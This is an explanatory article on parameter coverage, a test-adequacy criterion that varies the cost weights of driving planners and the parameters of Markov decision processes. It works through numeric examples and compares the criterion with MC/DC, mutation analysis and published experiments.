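# Parameter coverage: testing Markov decision processes and control policies by varying their parameters

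## Decision systems, their parameters and test coverage

Parameter coverage is a criterion for judging tests of systems that choose actions under uncertainty, such as the software that steers a driverless car. A test covers a parameter if changing the parameter's value can change what the system does in that test. Laurent, Klikovits and colleagues proposed the criterion in *Parameter Coverage for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems under Uncertainty* (2023) for driving systems, whose decisions depend on numbers such as cost components and thresholds. Researchers who verify probabilistic models by computer also vary parameters, but their parameters usually describe the outside world, and they want to find the values at which a stated requirement fails.

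### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated choices whose outcomes depend on chance. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of actions. Each state has at least one available action. For each state and each action available there, the model gives a probability for every possible next state, and these probabilities sum to one. Engineers use MDPs to model systems such as network protocols, distributed algorithms and safety-critical controllers (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*).

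For example, a robot might have to carry a parcel across a warehouse. It can be in three states: waiting, delivered or broken. The delivered and broken states are final. While waiting, the robot can choose between two actions, "cross" and "detour". "Cross" takes it over a wet floor, where it delivers the parcel with probability 0.98 and slips and breaks with probability 0.02. If it chooses "detour", it delivers the parcel with probability 0.76, breaks with probability 0.04, and finds the way blocked with probability 0.20, in which case it returns to waiting and chooses again.

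A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its name varies by field, and *1–2–3–Go!* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) lists strategy, scheduler, adversary and controller. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains in the model, so one can calculate how likely each outcome is. The robot that always crosses delivers with probability 0.98. For the robot that always takes the detour, the probability x of eventual delivery satisfies x = 0.76 + 0.20x, which gives x = 0.95, so crossing is the better policy.

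That conclusion depends on the figure of 0.02, which is an assumption about the floor the robot crosses. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, observe that standard analyses treat all probabilities as precisely known, which is often too strong an assumption for quantities such as component fault rates and packet losses. A parametric MDP replaces such numbers with symbols. The robot now slips with probability p and delivers with probability 1 − p when it crosses, and each value of p yields an ordinary MDP. A configuration assigns a value to every parameter; papers on model checking (the automatic verification of such models) call it a valuation or an instantiation.

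The detour becomes the better policy once p exceeds 0.05. At p = 0.10, for example, crossing delivers with probability 0.90, while the detour still delivers with probability 0.95. Chi and colleagues point out that because the best policy can differ across the parameter space in this way, the best achievable result is hard to write as a single formula when there are many parameters. If the robot always crosses and its owner requires delivery with probability at least 0.93, the requirement holds up to p = 0.07. The values above 0.07, where it fails, make up the violating region.

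The general definition is not limited to a single symbol on a single action. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) allows a transition probability to be any ratio of polynomials in the parameters, and the same parameter can appear at several transitions. Raising that parameter may then help in one state and hurt in another. Some assignments don't define a model because they give invalid probabilities such as 6/5, and the analysis has to exclude them. Azeem and colleagues use a still wider definition in which a parameter may change the set of states, for instance by setting the number of participants in a protocol.

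Parametric models contain two layers of uncertainty. Even with p fixed at 0.02, the robot may or may not slip on a given trip. The value of p is also uncertain, since it may be 0.02 on one floor and 0.10 on another. More trips over the same floor do not determine p for other floors.

### Planners that minimise a weighted cost

Many decision systems come with no such model of the world around them. In *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner*, Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019) studied one such system, a planner supplied by an industrial partner that decides where a driverless car will drive over the next few seconds. At every timestep, the planner lists short paths from the front of the car to a grid of points ahead, computes a cost for each path and chooses the one with the lowest cost. The cost depends on six weights. One multiplies the highest lateral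 acceleration along the path. The other five are fixed penalties for exceeding limits on lateral acceleration, speed, acceleration, deceleration and curvature.

This invented example shows how a weight can affect a planner's choice. A parked car blocks the lane, so the planner must swerve or stop. Swerving involves a lateral acceleration of 3 metres per second squared and breaks no limit. Stopping involves no lateral acceleration but exceeds the deceleration limit, which carries a penalty of 10. The planner multiplies lateral acceleration by the weight and chooses the path with the lower total penalty. With a weight of 2, swerving has a penalty of 6, so the car swerves. Raising the weight to 3 increases that penalty to 9 and doesn't change the choice, but raising it to 4 increases it to 12, so the car stops.

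Such a planner is also a policy, because it picks an action in every situation. But without an MDP of the surrounding traffic, nobody can calculate how often it will fail, so engineers run it in a simulator. Each test is a scenario, which consists of a road map, the car's starting position and speed, its destination, the other vehicles and their movements, and a time limit. *Shake Those System Parameters!* (Laurent and Arcaini, 2021) uses the term "decision systems" for the wider class of programs that weigh several aspects of a problem in a mathematical function.

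### Where the parameters sit

Cost weights, thresholds and controller gains are decision parameters, the numbers that designers set inside the decision rule. Each has a stated meaning, so a tester who changes one and reruns the same scenario can learn how that factor affects the decision. In the parked-car example, the change from 2 to 4 shows that the weight on lateral acceleration affected the decision to swerve.

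Slip probabilities, friction values and packet-loss rates are environment parameters. Varying them changes the conditions the system runs in but not the system itself, so the results show under which conditions it still does its job. *Paracosm* (2019), which presents a language and tool for building simulated driving tests, measures coverage over parameters of this kind. The paper says it does not measure coverage inside the system under test because nobody yet understood what coverage of a neural network's internals would mean.

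A neural network also has parameters, the weights it learns in training. Laurent and colleagues noted in 2019 that networks resemble their planner because numerical values, rather than logical branches, govern the behaviour of both. The likeness is only partial, because no designer gave the learned weights a meaning. If a tester alters one weight out of millions and the car steers differently, the tester knows that the weight affected that run, but not which consideration, if any, it stood for.

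### Coverage criteria

Nobody can test a program of any size on every possible input, so testers use a coverage criterion, a rule that states what a set of tests must exercise before the testing counts as sufficient. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, written for developers and certifiers of aviation software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) insist that coverage is a measure and not a method of testing. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure coverage, usually as a percentage, to find which parts of the code the tests never reached.

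The simplest criterion is statement coverage, which requires tests to execute every statement at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example of how weak this requirement is. A program divides z by x if x > 1 and y = 0, then adds 1 to z if z = 2 or y > 1. The single input x = 2, y = 0, z = 4 executes every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first condition by mistake, this input would have produced the same result, so the test would not have revealed the error.

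Branch coverage, which the tutorial calls decision coverage, requires the tests to make each decision true at least once and false at least once. For example, a car might brake if an obstacle is close (A) or the light is red (B). The table compares the correct rule with two faulty ones.

| A | B | A or B (correct) | A and B | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | brake | brake | brake |
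| true | false | brake | no | brake |
| false | true | brake | no | no |
| false | false | no | no | no |

Tests on the second and fourth rows satisfy branch coverage, but a car that ignored red lights would pass both. Tests on the top and bottom rows produce both outcomes and give each condition both values, but all three rules give the same outcomes on those rows.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) closes this gap. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) defines it as requiring tests to show that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. The bottom three rows do this. Only A changes between the second and fourth rows, and the outcome changes with it. The same is true of B between the third and fourth rows. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while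 testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is about 11 tests instead of 1,024. The aviation guidance DO-178B requires MC/DC for level A software, which has the strictest coverage demands. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* requires it for the agency's safety-critical software unless a project obtains a waiver.

These criteria are much less informative for a cost-function planner. Laurent and Arcaini argue that simple tests can satisfy them while showing only one type of decision. The planner applies the same formula to many candidate paths at every timestep, so even a drive along an empty road can execute most of the code. In a 2019 paper, Laurent and colleagues adapted MC/DC from conditions to weights, requiring that for each weight there be at least one test in which some change to that weight alters the planner's behaviour. Unlike a condition, which has only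 one other value to try, a weight has infinitely many, so they used mutation analysis to choose a few.

### Mutation analysis

Mutation analysis measures how well a set of tests detects changes to a program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "if(x==y)" to "if(x!=y)", the example in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). A test kills a mutant by detecting its change, and mutants that no test detects survive.

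Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers by returning x if x > y and y otherwise. One mutant has "<" in place of ">". A test with the inputs 5 and 2 kills it, because the original returns 5 and the mutant returns 2, but a test with 3 and 3 does not, because both versions return 3. Another mutant has "≥" in place of ">". It takes a different branch only when the inputs are equal, and then both branches return the same number, so no test can kill it. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the mutation score, which is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones.

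*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) gives the usual justification for trusting this score, which is that competent programmers make small mistakes and that tests able to catch small faults also catch larger ones built from them. Laurent and colleagues made no such claim for their mutants, whose altered weights are meant to push the planner towards a different decision, not to imitate faults. A scenario kills a mutant when the altered planner drives differently enough from the original.

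### Why driving resists a pass/fail verdict

An ordinary test needs an oracle to decide whether a system passes or fails. Zhang (2025), in *Validating Autonomous Driving*, describes an oracle as a mechanism for checking that the output for a given input is correct. For the warehouse robot, the oracle checks whether the probability of delivery is at least 0.93. Driving has no comparable definition of a correct path.

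Laurent and colleagues reject crashes as an oracle because a car can drive badly without hitting anything, and it can also make the best available decision and still crash. In their simulator, the other vehicles follow courses fixed at the start and never react to the car under test, so it is easy to imagine a crash the car could not avoid. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists one response to this problem, a metric called avoidable collision. Identifying the avoidable crashes still requires judging what a better driver could have done.

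For each drive, Laurent and colleagues recorded the smallest distance between the car and any other object, and the highest acceleration along the path. A tester can use these figures to show that two drives differ, and by how much, without deciding whether either was correct.

### Two uses of variation

A tester may change a parameter and rerun the system for either of two purposes, and the procedure looks much the same for both.

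One use of varying parameters is to judge a set of tests. The tester keeps the scenario, changes a decision parameter and compares the new run with the original. If the behaviour differs, the scenario exercises that parameter. If no change to the parameter makes a difference in any scenario, either the tests are too narrow or the parameter never affects the behaviour. The altered planner is used only for testing. The comparison needs no oracle because it doesn't check whether either run is correct, so a difference between the runs is not evidence of a fault.

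The other job is to find failures. The tester usually leaves the system unchanged, varies environment parameters and checks each configuration against a requirement. In an example from Chi and colleagues, a tester draws packet-loss and interference values from a distribution chosen to represent the places where a network protocol will run, and checks reliability and delay at each draw. A single draw may reveal violations of several requirements. The result is a finding about the system, and its usefulness is limited by how well the requirement and the range of values were chosen.

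Testers can vary cost weights either to measure parameter coverage or to look for dangerous settings. To measure coverage, they compare the new run with the original run; to look for dangerous settings, they compare it with a requirement. Published descriptions sometimes blur this distinction. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes weight coverage, the earlier name for parameter coverage of cost weights, as coverage of "the possible configurations of the path planner under test". Under the 2019 definition from Laurent and colleagues, a weight is covered if one altered value changes the car's behaviour in some scenario. A planner can therefore reach full weight coverage when testers have tried only a handful of its possible configurations and checked none of them for safety.

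## Why testing one fixed configuration is not enough

Suppose an engineer tests a planner only in the configuration that will ship. The tests may exercise only a few of the considerations that its designers built in, the world may differ from the engineer's estimate of it, and the designers may later change the parameter values. Each possibility is a reason to vary parameters during testing, but each calls for varying different ones.

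### Exercising every type of decision

In a five-page conference paper in 2021, Laurent and Arcaini asked what makes a set of tests good enough for a decision system. With the role of the parameters spelled out, their argument runs as follows:

1. A good set of tests exercises every type of decision the system can make.
2. Tests can satisfy structural criteria, such as statement and branch coverage, while showing only one type of decision.
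3. The system's parameters mark out its types of decision.
4. So the tests should exercise the parameters.

Requiring tests to exercise every type of decision is a reasonable minimum. If a planner gives way wrongly, tests in which it never has to give way cannot reveal the fault. But a test in which it does give way doesn't establish that it did so correctly.

Structural coverage can require little, as a planner on an empty road shows. Suppose the planner multiplies lateral acceleration by a weight of 2 and adds fixed penalties for exceeding limits: 8 for lateral acceleration, 20 for speed, 5 for acceleration, 10 for deceleration and 6 for curvature. At one timestep, it compares five candidate paths.

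| Candidate path | What adds to its cost | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep straight at a steady speed | nothing | 0 |
| Drift gently to one side | lateral acceleration of 1, times 2 | 2 |
| Brake hard | deceleration penalty | 10 |
| Swerve sharply | lateral acceleration of 5, times 2; lateral acceleration and curvature penalties | 24 |
| Accelerate hard past the speed limit | acceleration and speed penalties | 25 |

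The planner computes all six terms, and each of the five limit checks is true for some candidates and false for others. This one drive therefore gives the cost function full statement and branch coverage. It also satisfies MC/DC, because each check contains a single condition. Yet the planner only decides to keep straight, and it would do so with any positive weights, since every other path costs more than zero. Laurent and colleagues included a similar drive in their 2019 experiment, with one car passing in the opposite direction in another lane. That drive covered none of the six weights.

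If we add a test that drives past a parked car, the planner must swerve or stop. This is the first test in which a weight affects the outcome, but structural coverage of the cost function stays at 100%.

The link between parameters and types of decision is harder to defend. Laurent and colleagues (2023) supported it by noting that parameter values affect the system's final decisions, but one parameter can affect several types of decision. In the industrial planner, the penalty for exceeding the lateral acceleration limit serves safety, comfort, road rules and the physical limits of the vehicle. Laurent and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not tell whether the planner had made any two decisions for the same reasons. They used the weights as a proxy because they had no list of decision types.

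Two different decisions can depend on the same weight. Suppose the weight on lateral acceleration is 2 and the car approaches a bend. Holding its speed means a lateral acceleration of 4, which breaks no limit and gives a penalty of 8. Braking hard gives a penalty of 10, so the car holds its speed. If the weight were 3, holding speed would give a penalty of 12 and the car would brake. The bend therefore covers this weight. The same weight also determines whether the car swerves around a parked car, but a test set containing only the bend would never show that manoeuvre.

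The argument depends on what "type of decision" means. If a type is whatever depends on a given parameter, then each parameter has a corresponding type by definition, but it is no longer obvious that good tests must exercise every type. If types are manoeuvres such as overtaking and giving way, the link between parameters and types is an empirical claim, and the bend is a counterexample to any strict version of it. Both readings still allow the weaker conclusion that when no test covers a weight, the tests provide no evidence that the corresponding consideration makes any difference. Laurent and colleagues made a similar claim in 2019, when they called coverage of every weight a minimal condition for testing the planner.

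Laurent and Arcaini compared their criterion with structural coverage on one path planner for autonomous driving and concluded that it was effective. They also suggested that it can help explain why a system made a decision during a test.

### How well structural coverage finds faults

Software can now generate tests to satisfy a structural coverage criterion, and it can stop at the empty road if that test satisfies the criterion. A competent engineer would presumably continue, since the requirements call for other tests. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) measured how many faults tests generated this way find.

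Gay and colleagues used seven systems: four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking with the space station, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each system, they made 250 mutants with one fault each and discarded those they could identify as equivalent. They then used a model checker to generate tests to satisfy four criteria, including MC/DC, and reduced these to 50 small test sets per criterion by removing tests that added no coverage. They compared each set with randomly generated tests, matching the total number of steps because larger test sets tend to find more faults whatever their quality.

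The table gives the median percentage of mutants that the tests killed when the oracle checked only the system's outputs. Observable MC/DC is a stricter criterion that requires each condition to affect its decision and, through that decision, something the oracle can check.

| System | MC/DC tests | Random tests of equal size | Observable MC/DC tests | Random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
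| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3 | 78.2 | 97.5 | 77.4 |
| Cockpit display 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 90.5 | 83.5 |
| Cockpit display 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 43.3 | 12.1 |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 58.3 | 15.4 |

On all four avionics systems, the MC/DC tests found fewer faults than random tests. The tests for the first cockpit display achieved 100% MC/DC coverage and still missed more than four-fifths of the faults. Gay and colleagues attribute this partly to masking, in which later computations keep a faulty internal value from affecting the output. The generated tests were also short and left most inputs at default values, so a fault had little chance to reach an output.

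Random testing did much worse on the docking and infusion pump systems, because large parts of their behaviour start only after a specific sequence of inputs, which random tests seldom produce. Directed tests did much better on these two systems, but the MC/DC tests still found fewer than half of the faults.

Observable MC/DC beat random testing on every system in the table. Parameter coverage is similar in that a weight that changes a cost inside the planner without changing the drive doesn't count as covered. Parameter coverage might therefore avoid some masking, but the study doesn't test this, since its mutants had altered operators and variables, not cost weights. In 2019, Laurent and colleagues left to future work whether weight coverage goes with good fault detection.

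Coverage worked better for choosing among random tests. For the vertical flight guidance system, random tests selected to preserve Observable MC/DC coverage found 90.7% of the faults, compared with 80.2% for unselected random tests of equal size. Most gains were smaller, and there was usually no gain on the docking and infusion pump systems. Gay and colleagues conclude that coverage is more useful for checking tests than for generating them.

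They also tested an early version of the infusion pump manager that had seven real faults. Only 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed on it, against 27.3% of the random tests, again with the oracle that checked only outputs. These figures count failing tests, so a single fault that is easy to trigger can raise them substantially. Many of the real faults were omissions, such as a missing check that let the pump begin an infusion with an empty drug reservoir. A criterion based on the existing code cannot require tests of missing code. Parameter coverage has the same limit. If designers forgot to give the planner a penalty for passing close to a cyclist, there is no weight for a tester to vary.

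### Judging a policy at estimated probabilities

Designers judge a policy by calculating its performance under estimated probabilities for how the environment behaves. A policy that meets its requirement in this calculation may still fail in use, because the true probabilities usually differ from the estimates.

ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, uses such estimates. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), its designers model the problem as an MDP whose probabilities represent uncertainty about the outcome of each manoeuvre. They then optimise a numerical table, and the system selects the manoeuvre with the lowest cost in that table. If the probabilities are wrong, the costs may be wrong too.

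Few dispute that the estimates contain errors. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) notes that the values typically come from historical data and prior experience.

Suppose an engineer watches the warehouse robot cross the wet floor 50 times, sees it slip once and estimates the slip probability at 0.02. If the true value were 0.08, the robot would deliver with probability 0.92, below the required 0.93. The engineer would still have about an 8% chance of seeing at most one slip in 50 crossings (0.92⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.08 × 0.92⁴⁹).

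Rare events are a bigger problem because they may never appear in the data. If the true slip probability is 0.02, there is a 36% chance that 50 crossings include no slip, and the engineer might then leave slipping out of the model. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) notes a similar problem in transport planning, where modellers lack historical data on unlikely events and often ignore them.

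An error in an estimate does not always cause a failure, though. The robot that always crosses meets its requirement at any slip probability up to 0.07, so it still succeeds if the estimate is 0.02 and the true value is 0.03. A designer needs to know how far the probabilities can move before the policy fails, and whether the true values could plausibly be that far from the estimates.

Designers can also allow for errors when they compute the policy. In a robust MDP, they replace the estimates with a set of possible values and choose the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2020) applies this idea to a simplified aircraft encounter with sensor errors, replacing an earlier model's fixed probabilities for the other aircraft's movements with intervals. In two examples from *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement,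 2018), robust policies improved the worst case and still performed reasonably at the original estimates.

Robust methods still need testing, because someone has to choose the set of probabilities they cover. Some methods let the probabilities for each state and action vary separately, so the worst case may combine values that would never occur together. Goyal and Grand-Clement instead make the probabilities depend on shared factors, just as humid weather might make every floor in a warehouse slippery. Either way, the guarantee covers only the values in the set. Tests with values outside it can show what happens if the set is too narrow.

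### Retuning after release

Designers also change systems that are already in use. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024 while pulling over at low speed. *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Recalled After Driving Into Pole* (Hope, 2024), citing The Verge, reported that the recall covered 672 vehicles and that the software update would correct an error that "assigned a low damage score" to the pole. This score seems much like a decision parameter.

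Later recalls concerned how the cars prioritised different aims. In November 2025, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would no longer prioritise moving out of other vehicles' way in certain situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links 12 citations and no collisions to the earlier behaviour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Engineers can change priorities by adjusting a weight, rewriting code or retraining a network. The recalls are therefore evidence that the balance between a system's aims changes after release, but weaker evidence that anyone changed a particular weight.

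Retuning can make an existing set of tests less useful. If designers raise the weight on lateral acceleration from 2 to 4, the parked-car test that used to produce a swerve now produces a stop, and the test set may no longer include a swerve. The designers therefore need to rerun the tests and measure coverage again.

They could leave the value 4 untested at the first release and test it when they wanted to use it, which may take less work if they rarely retune. Testing a range in advance makes more sense when designers expect frequent changes or are still choosing among settings. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the designers of ACAS X tune its parameters with surrogate models. A surrogate model approximates the full evaluation with less computation, so designers can compare many more settings than they could evaluate in full.

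### Whether only the shipped configuration matters

Some, but not all, uses of a changed value are open to the objection that behaviour with other weights is irrelevant because only the shipped configuration will ever drive a car.

When a tester changes a weight only to measure coverage, the result applies to the shipped configuration and the test, even if nobody would ship the new value. Laurent and colleagues could therefore multiply weights by factors as extreme as 0 and 10. But if the planner crashes with a tenfold weight, that is not evidence against the shipped planner.

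A crash matters if the designers might deploy the altered weight. In that case, measuring coverage does not replace checking the configuration with that weight against the requirements.

The objection doesn't apply to varying the environment, because designers who ship a fixed policy still can't control the friction of the roads or the behaviour of other drivers.

### Weighting configurations by probability

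Testing the warehouse robot at a slip probability of 0.60 seems wasteful if hardly any floor is that slippery, so a tester can assign a probability to each configuration and spend most of the effort on the likely ones.

Suppose 90% of floors have a slip probability of 0.02, 9% have 0.05, and the remaining 1%, which are oily, have 0.30. For a robot that always crosses, the average probability of delivery is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 0.97. The robot misses its requirement of 0.93 only on the oily floors. The violating region therefore has a mass of 0.01, which is the probability that a floor drawn at random from this distribution falls in it.

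The weighting saves effort, but the average is a poor guide for the owner of an oily floor, whose robot breaks on 30% of its crossings. The tester may also miss the problem, since a random sample of 100 floors has a 37% chance of containing no oily ones. If the consequences are severe, it makes sense to test even rare floors like these deliberately.

The distribution is also an estimate, and it is likely to be least reliable for rare conditions, where data are scarce. If 5% of floors turn out to be oily, the mass of the violating region is five times the tester's figure, even though the robot hasn't changed. The same can happen when the manufacturer starts selling to a different kind of warehouse.

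A tester who changes a cost weight as a probe doesn't need to estimate how likely the new value is, because the designers set the weight. It is more useful to ask how large a change it takes to alter the decision. Laurent and colleagues doubted whether a scenario meaningfully covers a weight if only a massive change has any effect.

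## Parameter coverage for weighted decision rules

The 2019 definition of weight coverage puts no limit on the size of the change. Laurent and colleagues wrote it for a planner with weights w = (w₁, …, wₖ) and a metric M. The metric picks out what the tester compares between two drives, such as the path itself or the smallest distance to another vehicle. If P(w, s) is the drive that the planner produces in scenario s, the definition reads:

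> Scenario s covers weight wᵢ with respect to M if M(P(w′, s)) ≠ M(P(w, s)) for some w′ that differs from w only in the i-th weight.

A scenario covers a weight if changing only that weight to some other value would make the drive differ on the chosen metric. Different scenarios in a test set may cover different weights.

As written, the definition allows negative weights, which would let even a test on an empty road cover almost any weight. In the earlier example of a car on an empty road, drifting gently to one side cost 2 and keeping straight cost nothing. If the weight on lateral acceleration were −2, drifting would cost −2, and the car would drift even though it had nothing to avoid. The definition therefore needs a stated range of values, and Laurent and colleagues tried no negative ones.

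A weight can add to the cost of a path without affecting which path is chosen. Suppose a car enters a 30 km/h zone at 60 km/h. Every path it could follow over the next second breaks the speed limit, so every path carries the speeding penalty. Doubling the penalty raises all the costs by the same amount, so the cheapest path stays the cheapest. Laurent and colleagues point out that a weight can change the decision only if it changes the costs of different paths by different amounts. Even then, the difference has to be large enough to make another path the cheapest.

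### Comparison with MC/DC

Weight coverage and MC/DC require similar evidence, but testers collect it differently. In the earlier braking example, a tester shows that the light matters by running one test with a red light and one without, with no obstacle in either. Both tests run the program that will ship, and the tester knows what the car should do in each. To show that a weight matters, the tester runs one scenario twice, altering the planner for the second run. Nobody knows what the altered planner should do, so the two runs produce only one test, without a known correct answer.

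MC/DC, as Chilenski and Miller define it, also requires each condition to affect the outcome correctly. Weight coverage drops that requirement. Its minimum number of tests is one, because a single scenario with several trade-offs can cover all the weights.

### An example with three manoeuvres

Suppose a car approaches a cyclist and its planner compares three manoeuvres. The planner multiplies a risk score by 10 and lateral acceleration by 2, and adds 5 for breaking the speed limit.

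| Manoeuvre | Risk | Lateral acceleration | Speeding | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 0.6 | 0 | no | 6 |
| Swerve | 0.1 | 2 | no | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Speed past | 0.2 | 1 | yes | 2 + 2 + 5 = 9 |

In this scenario, the car swerves. We can check whether the scenario covers a weight by solving for the value of that weight at which the decision changes.

- **Lateral acceleration.** With weight a, swerving costs 1 + 2a and keeping the lane still costs 6. The car keeps its lane once a exceeds 2.5. Speeding past costs 7 + a, so it is never the cheapest.
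- **Risk.** With weight r, keeping the lane costs 0.6r and swerving costs 0.1r + 4. The car keeps its lane once r falls below 8. Speeding past costs 0.2r + 7, which is always more than swerving.
- **Speeding.** With penalty v, speeding past costs 4 + v. The car speeds past once v falls below 1.

The scenario covers all three weights, but the results for risk and lateral acceleration are not independent. Both describe the choice between swerving and keeping the lane, which depends only on the ratio of the two weights. The car swerves as long as the risk weight is more than four times the lateral acceleration weight, so a tester can make it keep the lane by either lowering the risk weight or raising the lateral acceleration weight enough.

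### Seven multipliers

Nobody can solve for these values by hand for a real planner, because a drive involves many decisions in a row, each with many candidate paths, and each decision affects the next. Laurent and colleagues instead multiply each weight in turn by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10, and rerun the scenario each time. They chose these factors to sample changes of different sizes, with 0 removing the weight's effect. The table shows what the car near the cyclist does with each of the 21 altered planners.

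| Multiplier | Risk weight changed | Lateral acceleration weight changed | Speeding penalty changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps lane | swerves | speeds past |
| 0.5 | keeps lane | swerves | swerves |
| 0.9 | swerves | swerves | swerves |
| 1.1 | swerves | swerves | swerves |
| 1.5 | swerves | keeps lane | swerves |
| 2 | swerves | keeps lane | swerves |
| 10 | swerves | keeps lane | swerves |

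Six of the 21 mutants change the decision, and together they cover all three weights. Changing any weight by 10% does not affect the decision. Only the multiplier 0 covers the speeding penalty, because the penalty has to fall by more than 80% before the car speeds past.

If a multiplier changes the drive, the scenario covers the weight by definition. If none does, the tester can only estimate that the scenario doesn't cover it, since an untried value might have changed the drive. Laurent and colleagues argue that the risk is small because their planner's cost function is linear, so any value that changed the drive when no mutant did would have to alter the weight more than the mutants did.

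The argument holds for the path comparison. The cost of each manoeuvre plotted against a single weight is a straight line, so the original choice stays cheapest over one unbroken range of values. If it is cheapest at both 0 and ten times the original weight, it is cheapest everywhere in between. The same is true of a whole drive, because the car keeps meeting the same situations until some decision changes. So if the simulator gives identical results each time, any weight that changes the drive at one of the other five multipliers also changes it at 0 or 10. The smaller changes still show how sensitive the drive is to the weight.

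Multiplying a weight of zero leaves it unchanged, so all seven mutants are identical to the original and the tester has to substitute other values. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system in which a language model tunes the cost function of a driving controller, choosing weights from the whole numbers 0 to 10. With so few values, a tester could try all ten alternatives for each weight instead of estimating.

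### Comparing the two drives

Laurent and colleagues compare the original drive with the altered one in three ways, each with a threshold that an expert can set:

- **Path.** The drives differ if at any moment the car's positions in them are further apart than the threshold. A car that follows the same line but arrives a second later therefore counts as driving differently.
- **Minimum distance.** The tester finds the car's closest approach to any other object in each drive and checks whether the two distances differ by more than the threshold.
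- **Maximum acceleration.** The tester does the same with the highest acceleration in each drive, as a measure of comfort.

These comparisons can disagree. Suppose the car passes the cyclist at 1 metre if it keeps its lane and at 2 metres if it swerves or speeds past, and that it accelerates forward only when speeding past. Removing the speeding penalty makes it speed past instead of swerving, which changes the path and the maximum forward acceleration but not the minimum distance. Halving the risk weight makes it keep its lane instead of swerving, which changes the path and the minimum distance but not the maximum forward acceleration. A tester who compared only minimum distance or only maximum forward acceleration would therefore miss at least one weight.

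The path comparison is the easiest to satisfy. If the car is never more than half a metre from where it was in the original drive, its closest approach to another object can't change by more than half a metre. So at the same threshold, the path comparison detects every mutant that the distance comparison detects.

None of the comparisons distinguishes better driving from worse. The distance comparison can kill a mutant for staying further from other vehicles as well as for nearly hitting them. *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shin, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for a different kind of mutant, which corrupts messages between parts of a driving system. A scenario kills such a mutant weakly if the steering or throttle changes without affecting safety. It kills the mutant strongly only if the altered car breaks a safety rule that the original car obeyed.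 This standard suits injected faults, which are supposed to be harmful, but a changed weight can alter the driving substantially and make the car safer.

### The 2019 experiment

The industrial partner had already calibrated the planner. Laurent and colleagues applied the seven multipliers to each of its six weights, which gave 42 mutants, and ran each one in ten scenarios. They set all three thresholds to zero, so any difference counted.

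They designed nine of the scenarios by hand and found the tenth, in which two objects cross the street just ahead of the car, by searching for dangerous situations. Three scenarios involve a parked car: one with no oncoming traffic, one with time to overtake before an oncoming car arrives, and one without enough time. In another three, the car turns right at a junction, which in left-hand traffic means crossing the opposite lane. In the remaining three, which take place on a single road, the car approaches a slowing vehicle, follows a slowing vehicle while a faster one comes up behind, or drives straight while a vehicle passes in the opposite lane.

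The table shows how many scenarios covered each weight under each comparison, and which multipliers changed the path in at least one scenario.

| Weight | Path | Distance | Acceleration | Multipliers that changed the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, lateral acceleration factor | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 10 |
| w₂, lateral acceleration limit | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0, 1.5, 2, 10 |
| w₃, speed limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
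| w₄, acceleration limit | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.5, 2, 10 |
| w₅, deceleration limit | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 1.1, 1.5, 2, 10 |
| w₆, curvature limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The tests covered all six weights according to the path comparison, but they missed the penalties for speeding and sharp curvature according to both of the other comparisons, leaving four covered.

Coverage can be full without most mutants changing the drive. In total across the individual results, the path comparison killed 21 of the 42 mutants, the distance comparison 16 and the acceleration comparison 7. The published table for the distance comparison wrongly gives a total of three weights for the multiplier 0.5. Its cells mark only two, and the column totals agree with the cells.

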